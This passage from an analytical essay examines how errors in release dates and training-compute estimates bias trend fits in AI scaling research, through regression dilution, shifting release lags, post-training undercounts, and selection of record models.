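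A model's name and release date may not identify a single system, even on the day of a test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic could route Claude Fable 5 requests that triggered a safeguard to the older Opus 4.8. A benchmark with many such requests would partly measure Opus 4.8, but its score would carry Fable 5's release date.

### Random errors and constant lags

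Some errors in release dates are random. An analyst may copy the wrong day from a news report, or use the announcement date for one model and the general-availability date for another. Such errors slightly flatten a trend, for reasons the next section explains.

A constant lag has a different effect. Suppose that compute grows steadily with the date on which training ends, and that every model comes out the same length of time afterwards. The relation to release date is then

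log₁₀(compute) = a + g × (release date − lag)

The slope is still g, but the whole line moves to the right. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM per year and the lag is seven months, as it was for GPT-4, the line through the release dates is 0.41 OOM lower than the line through the training dates (own calculation). At any given moment, the largest model that had finished training would therefore have used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest released model. This difference matters for estimating what companies have already trained, but not for estimating the growth rate.

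### Changing lags

If the lag between the end of training and release changes over time, the trend has a different slope by release date than by training date. In this example (own calculation), compute grows by 0.7 OOM, or fivefold, per year of training dates. The first model finishes training in May 2021 and is released eight months later, in January 2022. The last finishes in November 2025 and is released two months later, in January 2026. The lag shrinks by six months over four years of releases.

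The training dates are four and a half years apart, so compute has grown by 4.5 × 0.7 = 3.15 OOM. On a graph of release dates, that growth takes four years:

3.15 ÷ 4 = 0.79 OOM per year

This is 12.5% above the true 0.7, so fivefold yearly growth appears as about sixfold. In general, if the lag changes by c years per release year, the measured slope is g × (1 − c). Here c is −0.5 ÷ 4 = −0.125. Every release date in the example is correct, and the fit gives the right growth rate for released models. The error comes from reading that rate as the growth rate of training.

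The overstatement must also end eventually, because the lag cannot fall below zero. If the lag stayed at two months from January 2026 onward, measured growth would drop from 0.79 back to 0.7 OOM per year, even though developers were scaling as fast as before.

Some evidence suggests that lags have shrunk. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* cites GPT-4's seven-month lag and reports that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. It argues that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition. Two early cases and a general impression are not enough to estimate the rate of change, and the ten months for o1 may not start at the end of training. A six-month reduction is plausible for some developers, but nobody has shown it for the industry as a whole.

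The trend could also reverse. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. If lags grew by six months over four release years, the measured logarithmic growth rate would be 12.5% too low, so fivefold annual growth would appear as about fourfold (own calculation). Models that were never released would be missing from the graph.

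The way researchers collect dates can also create a lag that changes over time. Zhu took prices for most months from archived web pages but used live pages for August 2026. The live pages included many models that the archive had missed, so 141 of 496 models had their first recorded price in that month. Treating August as their release date would have made many older models look new, so Zhu ended the main analysis in July.

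Using the date a model entered a database would cause similar problems. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones may take months.

### Rounding to a month or a year

Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month of a model's release, and 1 July when it knows only the year. If releases are spread evenly over the period, the error has a standard deviation of about 9 days for dates rounded to the month and about 105 days for dates rounded to the year (own calculation). If compute grows by 0.7 OOM per year, these correspond to 0.02 and 0.20 OOM of growth. Rounding to the month hardly matters compared with the errors in the compute estimates, but rounding to the year adds an error two-thirds as large as the standard deviation for a Confident compute estimate.

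Dating a release to the midpoint of the period in which it is known to fall produces Berkson error, which leaves a linear slope right on average as long as releases are not bunched at one end of the period. Rounding to the start of the period makes every date too early, by six months on average if only the year is known. If all the dates have the same precision, this acts as a constant shift and does not bias the slope.

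Mixing rounded and exact dates removes that protection. Suppose half the models in a dataset came out during 2020 and half during 2024, evenly spread over each year. The newer models have exact dates, but the older ones have only a year, which a spreadsheet converts to 1 January 2020. The average release dates of the two groups are really 4 years apart, but the recorded averages are 4.5 years apart, so the fitted growth rate comes out 11% too low (own calculation). This bias could easily arise if older models have vaguer records than recent ones. Entering 1 July 2020 for the older models would remove it.

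Filled-in dates can also be hard to recognise. Epoch AI's list of database fields doesn't include one for date precision, so an actual date of 15 March looks the same as a March date whose missing day was filled in as the 15th. GPT-4's publication date is listed as 15 March 2023, one day after its release, and readers can't tell from the date alone whether it is a default or marks a real event.

An error of a day or two in a release date rarely affects a slope, but it can matter when a study uses a cut-off. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best available model. Moving GPT-4's release date by about a day, across a 90-day cut-off, changed one median gap from 12.63 to 8.54 ECI points. Such errors can also affect Epoch AI's label for frontier models, which depends on a model's rank by training compute on its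 release date. If two large models came out in the same month and one has a filled-in day, the database may put them in the wrong order.

### Which date to use

The end of training is the best date for measuring growth in training compute, but analysts seldom know it. They usually have to use the release date and consider how much the lag between the two may have changed. They can check the effect by repeating the fit with a plausible range of lags. If the lag shrank by zero to six months over four years, a growth rate of 0.79 OOM per year measured by release date would be 0.70 to 0.79 measured by end of training (own calculation).

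Researchers studying when people could use a capability need the date of general availability, in the country concerned if access differed by country. Those studying who could copy or modify a model need the date the weights were released. For a study of what developers could build, the announcement date can be the right one, as long as someone tested the model at the time.

The score and the date should always come from the same version of a model. The December 2024 version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and the April 2025 version scored 53%, so an entry that combined the December date with the April score would describe neither version.

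## Why errors in the horizontal variable flatten a slope

In the opening example, errors that averaged zero halved the slope fitted to the four invented models. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution, or attenuation bias. The psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904, and a short formula gives its size for classical errors.

### The dilution formula

Let x be the logarithm of a model's true compute, u the error and w the recorded value. With classical error,

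w = x + u

where u averages zero and is unrelated to x. Capability depends on the true value:

y = a + kx + e

Here k is the true slope, and e stands for everything else that makes a model better or worse than its compute would suggest.

Dividing the top and bottom of the least-squares formula by the number of models turns them into the covariance of the two variables and the variance of the horizontal one. Replacing x with w leaves the covariance at k × var(x), because u is unrelated to both x and e. But it raises the variance from var(x) to var(x) + var(u). As the number of models grows, the fitted slope therefore approaches

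k × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(u))

The fraction after k is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded values that comes from variance in the true values. For the four invented models, the true logarithms and the errors each had a variance of 1, so the ratio was one half.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) derives the same result for astronomy, where researchers fit models that infer the properties of stars from their light. Ting also simulated 10,000 points with evenly spread true x values, a true slope of 2 and errors only in x. When the spread of the true values was ten times the spread of the errors, the fitted slope was 1% too low. When the spreads were equal, it was 50% too low.

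Errors in recorded compute flatten the slope by shifting both ends of the fitted line. The models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated. Their scores reflect their lower true compute, which lowers the right-hand end of the line. At the other end, models whose compute was underestimated score better than their recorded compute would suggest, which raises the line there. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) connects this with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. It also points out that temporary biological variation in a patient has the same effect as a faulty instrument. Similarly, even an exact figure for a model's final training run is a noisy measure of the total compute used to develop it if the compute used outside that run varies between developers.

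### How much slope the compute errors remove

Suppose the true compute of a set of models ranges evenly from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a capability index. This slope is realistic. In Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP.

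Values spread evenly over a range R have a variance of R² ÷ 12, which is 0.75 for 3 OOM. The confidence labels give the error variance. For Likely records, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM, it is 0.37, and the fitted slope is

10 × 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.37) = 6.7 points per OOM

The next table gives the slope for each label, and for models that cover a narrower or wider range (own calculation).

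| Label | Error variance | Slope if true compute covers 1 OOM | 3 OOM | 6 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.09 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Likely | 0.37 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Speculative | 0.83 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

When training compute spans three orders of magnitude, errors at the Confident level reduce the estimated slope by a tenth, and errors at the Speculative level reduce it by more than half. With errors at the Likely level, about 8% of the models would have recorded compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, although none of them used that much.

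Flattening depends as much on the range of compute in the sample as on the records' confidence label. Confident records spanning one order of magnitude flatten the slope as much as Speculative records spanning three. A study of similar-sized models can therefore have better data than a historical study and still underestimate the slope by more.

Most datasets mix the labels, so the error variance to use is the average over all records, provided the errors average zero for small and large models alike. If each label covered a third of the models, the average variance would be 0.43 and the fitted slope would be 6.3. The Speculative third would contribute 64% of the error variance (own calculation). These figures assume that each record's error is as large as its label implies, but many Confident records are probably more accurate than that.

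The flattened slope of 6.7 points per OOM gives the best straight-line prediction of a new model's score when only its recorded compute is known and that record is about as reliable as the old ones. Forecasts of what further scaling will bring need the true slope, because a developer who actually trained with ten times as much compute would gain 10 points.

### Vertical errors and larger samples

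Suppose instead that the error is in the vertical variable, so the recorded score is y + v, where v is random and unrelated to compute. The score's covariance with compute and the variance of compute both stay the same on average, so the estimated slope is right on average. The extra scatter makes any one estimate less precise.

This is why poor compute estimates do less harm in a regression of compute on date. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over five years, all with Speculative compute figures and exact dates, and the true growth rate is 5× a year. If the compute errors were the only scatter, 95% of fits would give a growth rate between about 3.8× and 6.6× a year. With 400 models, the range would narrow to 4.3× to 5.8× (own calculation).

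With errors in the horizontal variable, a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong slope, as copying the four invented models did. In the example with 3 OOM and Likely errors, if the scores also scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 5 points, a typical 95% interval for the slope would run from about 5.4 to 8.0 with 100 models and from about 6.6 to 6.8 with 10,000 (own calculation). Neither interval includes the true value of 10. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes the same bias in machine learning, where it persists even if the training data are perfectly balanced and exactly labeled.

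### Errors in release dates

On a graph of compute against date, errors in the dates are errors in the horizontal variable, so they flatten the slope and lower the estimated growth rate. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 OOM, and that errors in the recorded dates have a standard deviation of three months. Such records would be poor, but a database that often mixed announcement and release dates could come close. For example, o3 was released 117 days after it was announced.

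The error variance is 0.25² = 0.0625 squared years. If the models span five years, the variance of the true dates is 25 ÷ 12 = 2.08 and the reliability ratio is 0.97, so the errors barely change the fitted slope, which is 0.68 OOM per year, or about 4.8×. If the models span one year, the variance of the true dates is only 0.083. The ratio drops to 0.57 and the slope to 0.40 OOM per year, or about 2.5×, which is half the yearly multiple that error-free dates would give (own calculation).

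The one-year result applies to a series that really lasts a year, such as all the models of a kind nobody had built before, but not to a year cut out of a longer series by recorded date. Suppose an analyst takes a ten-year database of evenly spread releases and keeps only the models recorded in 2022. Some models recorded in early January really came out in late 2021, and about as many came out later in 2022 than recorded. At every recorded date inside the series, the early and late errors balance, so the average true date equals the recorded one and the fit gives almost exactly 5× a year.

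If the number of releases grows at a constant percentage rate, more models come out just after any given date than just before it, so true dates are later than recorded ones on average. If releases double every year, the difference is about 16 days throughout the interior of the series (own calculation). Because the difference is constant there, it leaves the slope unchanged, as a constant release lag would.

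At the end of a series, no later models balance the errors. If the analyst's window ends at the last true release date and releases are evenly spread, a fit to the final year alone gives about 3.9× (own calculation). The slope flattens less than in the isolated year because only one end of the window lacks neighbours.

The same distinction applies to compute. The table's narrow column describes models whose true compute spans only one order of magnitude, not models an analyst picks from the middle of a much wider range based on their recorded compute.

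### Berkson error

With Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one, so x = w + u, with u unrelated to w. Substituting this into the equation for capability gives

y = a + kw + (ku + e)

The slope on the recorded value is still k, and the error adds to the scatter in the brackets. If the recorded values in the main example covered 3 OOM and the true values scattered around them with a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM, the fit would give 10 points per OOM on average, whereas classical errors of the same size give 6.7.

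The data used by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* probably contain Berkson error. Many of the 809 language models in their dataset were adapted from a smaller number of base models. When they had no count of fine-tuning tokens, they gave the adapted model the token count of its base model. The true totals are a little higher, by an amount that varies between adapted models. A constant shortfall does not change the slope, and the variation around it is Berkson error. This error is probably small here, because including fine-tuning tokens made little difference where the counts were known.

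This protection depends on the true relationship being a straight line. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near 100%. Averaging over models whose true compute differs from the recorded value makes the steep part of the curve shallower, even when the error is purely Berkson.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

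The dilution formula also assumes that the error in compute has nothing to do with the score. That fails when an analyst inferred the compute from the score. Suppose the reference curve is the straight line y = A + Kw. The analyst solves it for w and records

w = (y − A) ÷ K

This puts the model exactly on the reference line. A fit to only such models always returns the slope K, whatever their true compute was.

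In the general case, the fitted slope approaches

(k × var(x) + cov(u, e)) ÷ (var(x) + var(u))

The new term, cov(u, e), is the covariance between the errors in compute and the unexplained part of the score. It is positive for inferred compute, because a model that scores unusually well for its compute gets too high a compute figure. The positive covariance raises the estimated slope, while the larger variance lowers it. If the reference line is correct, the two effects cancel exactly.

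However, the reference line is usually fitted to models that have errors of their own. In the example with Likely errors and scores that scatter by 5 points, the fitted line has a slope of 6.7 and accounts for about 50% of the variance in scores. If the analyst adds an equal number of similar models, with compute inferred from that line, the slope stays at 6.7. But the line then accounts for 75% of the variance (own calculation), so the diluted slope looks better supported.

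Inferred compute can hide algorithmic progress completely. Suppose better algorithms add 5 points a year at fixed compute, and the reference line, fitted to last year's models, has the true slope of 10 points per order of magnitude. An analyst who infers compute from that line will record this year's models half an order of magnitude too high, which places them on last year's line. A regression on compute and date will then find no improvement from algorithms.

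The circularity is weaker in practice, because Epoch AI's median over several benchmarks puts a model near each curve rather than exactly on it. Using a different benchmark as the outcome weakens the circularity further but does not remove it, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

The same estimates are much less likely to bias the slope when they are on the vertical axis. In a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI inferred the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores and used these estimates in a regression of compute on date. Adding them did not noticeably change the results. Random errors in the estimates would only add scatter. But if the estimates were all too high, they could still steepen the line, because models missing from such a dataset are often recent.

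Noise in a score can also create a false slope when the score appears on both sides of a regression. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests whether developers improve their models more when they are further behind a rival. It measures performance with Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. The gap is the rival's rating minus the developer's old rating, and the improvement is the developer's new rating minus the old one. If chance makes the old rating 10 points too low, both the gap and the improvement look 10 points larger. Noise alone can therefore make developers seem to catch up. The study used the leaderboard's published sampling variances to remove the noise from the covariance between gap and improvement and from the variance of the gap. The estimate changed little because the gaps varied far more than the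 noise.

A related bias can arise even if every compute figure is exact. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress (2025)* considers what happens if developers choose how much compute to use partly according to the quality of their algorithms, which the data do not fully record. If they put the most compute behind their best algorithms, a regression will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute.

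### Where AI researchers have met the problem

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson acknowledged this problem early, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They used 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 to estimate how much research output depends on compute and on researchers' skill. They warned that noise in their compute figures would make compute look less important than it was. Some of the noise came from approximations in the compute estimates. The rest came from counting only the final training run, because earlier trial runs may have used a different share of total compute in each project.

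Besiroglu and colleagues averaged the results of several estimation methods to reduce the noise. They also expected minor errors to matter little because compute in their data varied by more than four orders of magnitude. That is a good argument if the errors were small. In the same year, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* put most compute estimates within a factor of about two of the truth. If that is a 90% interval and the models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, dilution removes only about 2% of the slope. Errors at the Likely level would remove 22% (own calculation).

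But Besiroglu and colleagues compared models published in the same year, and the range within a year may be much smaller than the range over the decade. If the range is two orders of magnitude, even errors within a factor of two would remove about 9% of the slope (own calculation). They reasonably conclude that their results may be underestimates, but their data do not show by how much.

Mertens and colleagues faced larger uncertainties. They regressed scores on compute, release period and developer, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted the scores to log-odds, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. For large proprietary models, they relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they described as subject to substantial uncertainty. When they repeated the analysis without those estimates, using 793 models, compute remained the main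 source of improvement at the frontier.

Leaving out the worst records is a useful test, but it removes many of the largest models and much of the spread in compute that protects a slope from dilution. GPT-4.5 shows how much a single estimate can matter. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 15 times the 2.7 × 10²⁶ obtained above from the midpoints of Epoch AI's hardware ranges. They compared GPT-4.5 with Llama 2-70B, the best model of their first period. They attributed a gain of 2.9 in log-odds to growth in compute, more than the whole observed gain of 2.5, and a loss of 1.3 to effects specific to the two models. They interpreted the loss as a sign that GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2-70B did relative to Meta's.

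A large overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also put the model at the far right of the graph and below the line. With the lower figure and the same slope, the contribution of compute falls to 2.0 and the model-specific effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.4 (own calculation). The hardware estimate is uncertain too, so this does not prove that GPT-4.5 was efficient.

In the same study, the slope is steeper for smaller models. Among major developers, the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute was 1.10 for models below the median size and 0.47 for those above it. Guesswork in the compute figures for the largest models could explain part of the difference, but so could a real decline in the returns to compute, and the two effects cannot be separated using the two regressions.

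Measurement error can also enter through a horizontal variable other than compute or date. METR's time horizon comes from a curve of a model's success rate against the time each task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Most human times are averages of successful attempts by software engineers, with about four attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, METR used an expert's value instead. Nguyen and Fithian include the accuracy of these times in a checklist for judging such measures, but assume in their own analysis that the times are accurate.

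If task lengths are recorded with error, the success curve becomes too shallow, and the estimated horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is too far from the average task length. If the true task lengths and the errors both follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, the longest recorded times are overestimates on average, so a model succeeds at tasks that look longer than they are. The horizon's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, is too large by a factor of one over the reliability ratio. With a ratio of 0.9, a model whose true horizon is 10 times the average task length would seem to have a horizon about 13 times the average (own calculation).

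Models with horizons below the average would seem worse than they are, so the estimated logarithmic growth rate of the horizons would be about 11% too high. The error flattens each model's success curve but makes the trend across models steeper. The real effect may be smaller, because METR's tasks cover a wide range, up to about 30 hours, and averaging several attempts reduces the error in each task's time.

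## Measuring the growth of compute: shifting definitions and record models

Random errors in the compute estimates do not bias a fit of compute on date. But the estimated growth rate can still be wrong if the records increasingly undercount compute, or if analysts use the recorded values to choose which models to include.

### Records that miss a growing share

Suppose true compute grows fivefold a year for four years. The records are complete at the start but miss half of the true compute by the end, and the shortfall grows steadily on the logarithmic scale. Losing half is a loss of 0.301 OOM, so the measured slope is

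0.699 − 0.301 ÷ 4 = 0.624 OOM per year

This is about 4.2× a year instead of 5× (own calculation). The difference would not be visible on the graph, because the points would still follow a straight line.

If the records stay complete for three years and the whole shortfall develops in the fourth, a fit to all four years gives growth of about 4.5×, while a fit to the final year alone gives 2.5× (own calculation, assuming evenly spaced releases). A late shortfall therefore distorts studies of recent changes in growth the most.

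Leaving out post-training compute could cause this kind of drift. The omission made little difference until about September 2024, so growth rates from data up to May 2024, including Epoch AI's baseline of 4–5× a year, are almost unaffected. Later estimates are more likely to be affected. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI coding software company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which builds on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% is the base model's pre-training, a record that counted only the base model would be too low by a factor of 6.7 (own calculation).

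Cursor specialises in adapting existing models for coding, so its shares may be unusually high. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a lower figure for a full language-model pipeline, in which reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of chip time, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. The largest developers don't publish the split. Epoch AI believes OpenAI prioritised post-training for GPT-5 because extra compute brought better returns there than in pre-training.

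Reinforcement learning's share of chip time overstates its share of operations, because the model spends much of that time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they gave 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, if reinforcement learning takes 17% of chip time, it accounts for only 3–8% of operations (own calculation, assuming that all other work ran at the pre-training rate).

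Counting post-training carelessly can therefore cause drift in the other direction. Suppose that reinforcement learning grows from nothing to half of training chip time over four years, and that it runs at 5% utilization while pre-training runs at 25%. An analyst who applies 25% to all of the chip time will overestimate the newest models' compute by a factor of 1.7, and growth of 5× per year will appear to be 5.7× per year (own calculation).

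Changes in pre-training utilization have a similar effect. Epoch AI found weak evidence, from 22 models, that utilization has grown 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. If analysts assumed the same utilization every year, this rise would make compute growth of 5× a year look like 4.5× (own calculation).

The drift stops when the missing share of compute stops changing. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that developers could scale up reinforcement learning so quickly only because they started from a very low base, and that similar increases will soon be impractical. If he is right, the share may level off, although Cursor's 85% figure suggests that it could exceed one half for some models before then.

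### Why record models attract overestimates

Many studies look only at the largest models, which they have to pick by recorded compute. This favours models with overestimated compute. If ten models have the same true compute and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of the ten records is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. That is a factor of about 3 for errors at the Confident level, 9 at the Likely level and 25 at the Speculative level (own calculation).

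These figures are the worst case, because real models differ in size, so part of the top model's lead is usually genuine. If true compute varies as much as the errors do (a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM each), the top record is too high by a factor of 4.6 on average (own calculation). Shared errors also weaken the effect, since an error common to all ten models doesn't change their ranking.

If the errors stay the same size and about the same number of models compete each year, selecting record models raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If the errors grow over time, the slope rises too. Suppose an analyst plots the top record each year from ten models with equal true compute, and the errors grow from the Confident to the Likely level over four years. The average overestimate rises from 0.46 to 0.94 OOM, which adds 0.12 OOM per year and makes 5× annual growth appear as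 about 6.6×. An increase in the number of competing models has a similar but smaller effect. With errors fixed at the Confident level, an increase from 10 to 30 models over the same four years would make 5× growth appear as about 5.5× (own calculation).

Errors are plausibly larger for newer models, because the leading developers now disclose less. This would raise the estimated growth rate, while leaving out post-training compute would lower it. The two effects could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

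A very high record also prevents later models from counting as records. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* warns against fitting trends to record-setting models because a few outliers can dominate the result. Its example is two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without them, the number of record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 rises from seven to nine, because smaller models released later now qualify. The estimated doubling time falls from 8.5 to 7.5 months in the paper's table, although the text gives the doubling time with AlphaGo as a year. The AlphaGo systems did use a great deal of compute, but a large overestimate of a model's compute would also keep later models from counting as records.

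### Growth rates under different frontier rules

Epoch AI compared several ways of choosing models in 2024, using data up to May of that year.

| Models included | Starting from | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Well above average for their time | 2010 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0× |
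| Top ten, without the AlphaGo outliers | about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top ten, with the AlphaGo outliers | about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Epoch AI previously defined a frontier model as one with compute "well above average", meaning at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean logarithm of compute within a two-year window. It replaced this definition with the top-ten rule, which it considers less sensitive to outliers and to small models. For the same period, the two rules give annual growth of 3.7× and 5.3×, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. After five years, the difference compounds to a factor of six (own calculation). The intervals do not include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

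Some of the differences in the table reflect real differences between groups of models. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so their 9.5× growth includes catching up that could not continue. The AlphaGo systems came out near the start of the period beginning in 2018, so including them raises the early end of the trend line and makes later growth look slower. Similarly large outliers near the end of the period would make growth look faster.

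The length of the list has little effect on the growth estimate. For every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, growth since 2010 was between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. But all these lists use the same recorded values, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias from models whose compute was overestimated.

Epoch AI also tested its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest model should have reached 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10²⁵ when Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models were 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because it relies on estimates for a few record models. Compute grew about 4.3× a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, but if the Gemini estimate were three times too high or too low, the true rate would be about 3× or 6× (own calculation).

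In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that training compute for all notable models since 2010 had grown 4.4× a year, close to the 4.1× in the table.

### Checking growth against chips and training time

Another way to check a growth rate is to measure the factors that produce compute. Epoch AI did this for frontier models released since 2018. It counted models that were in the top ten at release and excluded those adapted from an existing base model, as Composer 2.5 would be. A direct fit to the recorded compute of the remaining 63 models gave growth of 4.17× a year, with an 80% range of 3.74× to 4.62×.

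| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Product of all three, where known | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

Multiplying the separate growth rates for number of chips, training time and chip speed gives only about 3.6×, because missing data means each rate comes from a different set of models. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the three values for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the products. This gave 4.27×, close to the 4.17× from recorded compute. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, training time for a third and faster chips for the rest.

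This agreement makes a large mistake in the recorded trend less likely, but the two figures are not fully independent. For models whose compute Epoch AI estimated from their hardware, the product and the compute figure can differ only because of utilization. The check is more informative for models whose compute was estimated by counting operations or reported by the developer. Undisclosed post-training would not show up in either figure.

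The check is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias, since the 90% interval for the difference between the two growth rates runs from −0.4 to 0.7. Results were similar for the top 5 and top 15 and for starting years from 2017 to 2019, although chip speed grew by 1.6× a year when the data began in 2017.

The separate trends can also help distinguish drift from a real slowdown. Epoch AI found that training time for the top five language models has grown by 1.4× a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and it expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year (own calculation). On a graph of total compute, this slowdown could look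 like the result of missing post-training compute, but the data on training time would show the cause.

### What resampling captures

Epoch AI calculated its 80% range using a resampling method called the bootstrap. It drew 63 models at random from the list of 63, allowing repeats, so some models could appear several times and others not at all. It then fitted a line to the new list and recorded the slope. It repeated this 500 times and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results.

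The range shows how much the growth rate depends on which models are in the data. It also reflects independent errors in the compute figures, because those errors add to the scatter of the points. But every resample uses the same recorded values. If recent records miss half the compute, nearly all 500 slopes will be too low. If overestimated models are overrepresented in the list, resampling from it will not correct this.

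*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in each of 1,000 resamples. The analysts chose this range because it matched the differences between two estimation methods on a few papers. This step adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM, a little over half the Confident level (own calculation). It widens the interval but can't represent drift, because the added errors average to zero and are independent between models. It also partly double-counts uncertainty, since the recorded values already contain errors.

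To represent a shared error, an analyst has to change many records together. Denain and Wu did this when they estimated the cost of training runs. In each of 50,000 simulations, they drew one utilization level and one price per chip-hour for all models, because they thought these depended mostly on market conditions. To estimate uncertainty in a growth rate, the analyst must also let the shared error change over time, since a constant error doesn't change the slope. For example, if records start out complete but might miss up to half of compute four years later, measured growth of 4.2× a year would be consistent with true growth of 4.2× to 5× a year (own calculation).

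### The lowest compute that reaches a capability

Selection causes the opposite error when analysts look for the model that needed the least compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, is an example. It estimates catch-up progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, for instance because developers can train new models on the output of older ones.

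The analysis combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, such as 20, 25 and 30, it used the models that had reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The weighted mean across thresholds was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The median was 16× a year.

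Models whose compute analysts have underestimated are more likely to set these low records. Suppose ten models reach a threshold over one year, all with the same true compute and errors at the Likely level. On average, the first model's estimate is correct, but the lowest of the ten estimates is 0.94 OOM too low. The required compute would appear to fall almost ninefold in a year without any algorithmic progress, even if the errors did not get worse (own calculation). In a study of the largest models, true growth soon makes old models too small to compete for the record. Here, every model above the threshold remains eligible, so the lowest record can only fall.

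An early version of the analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year because the database had compute figures that the author judged wrong for a couple of models, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The author corrected the clearest errors and used only estimates rated Confident or Likely for the main result, but the results still vary enormously between thresholds.

| Compute estimates used | Weighted mean | Median | Range across thresholds |
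|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 47× | 13× | 1.2× to 19,000× |
| Confident and Likely | 57× | 16× | 2.1× to 30,000× |
| All | 55× | 70× | 8.6× to 3 × 10¹⁶× |

The author chose the weights by judgement and gave zero weight to thresholds of 50 and above, where there were few models. The threshold at a score of 45 still has a large influence. Its estimated fall was 30,000× a year, and removing it lowers the weighted mean from 57× to 25× (own calculation). The series at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much lower estimated compute, a drop that the author acknowledges is too large to reflect a week of algorithmic improvement.

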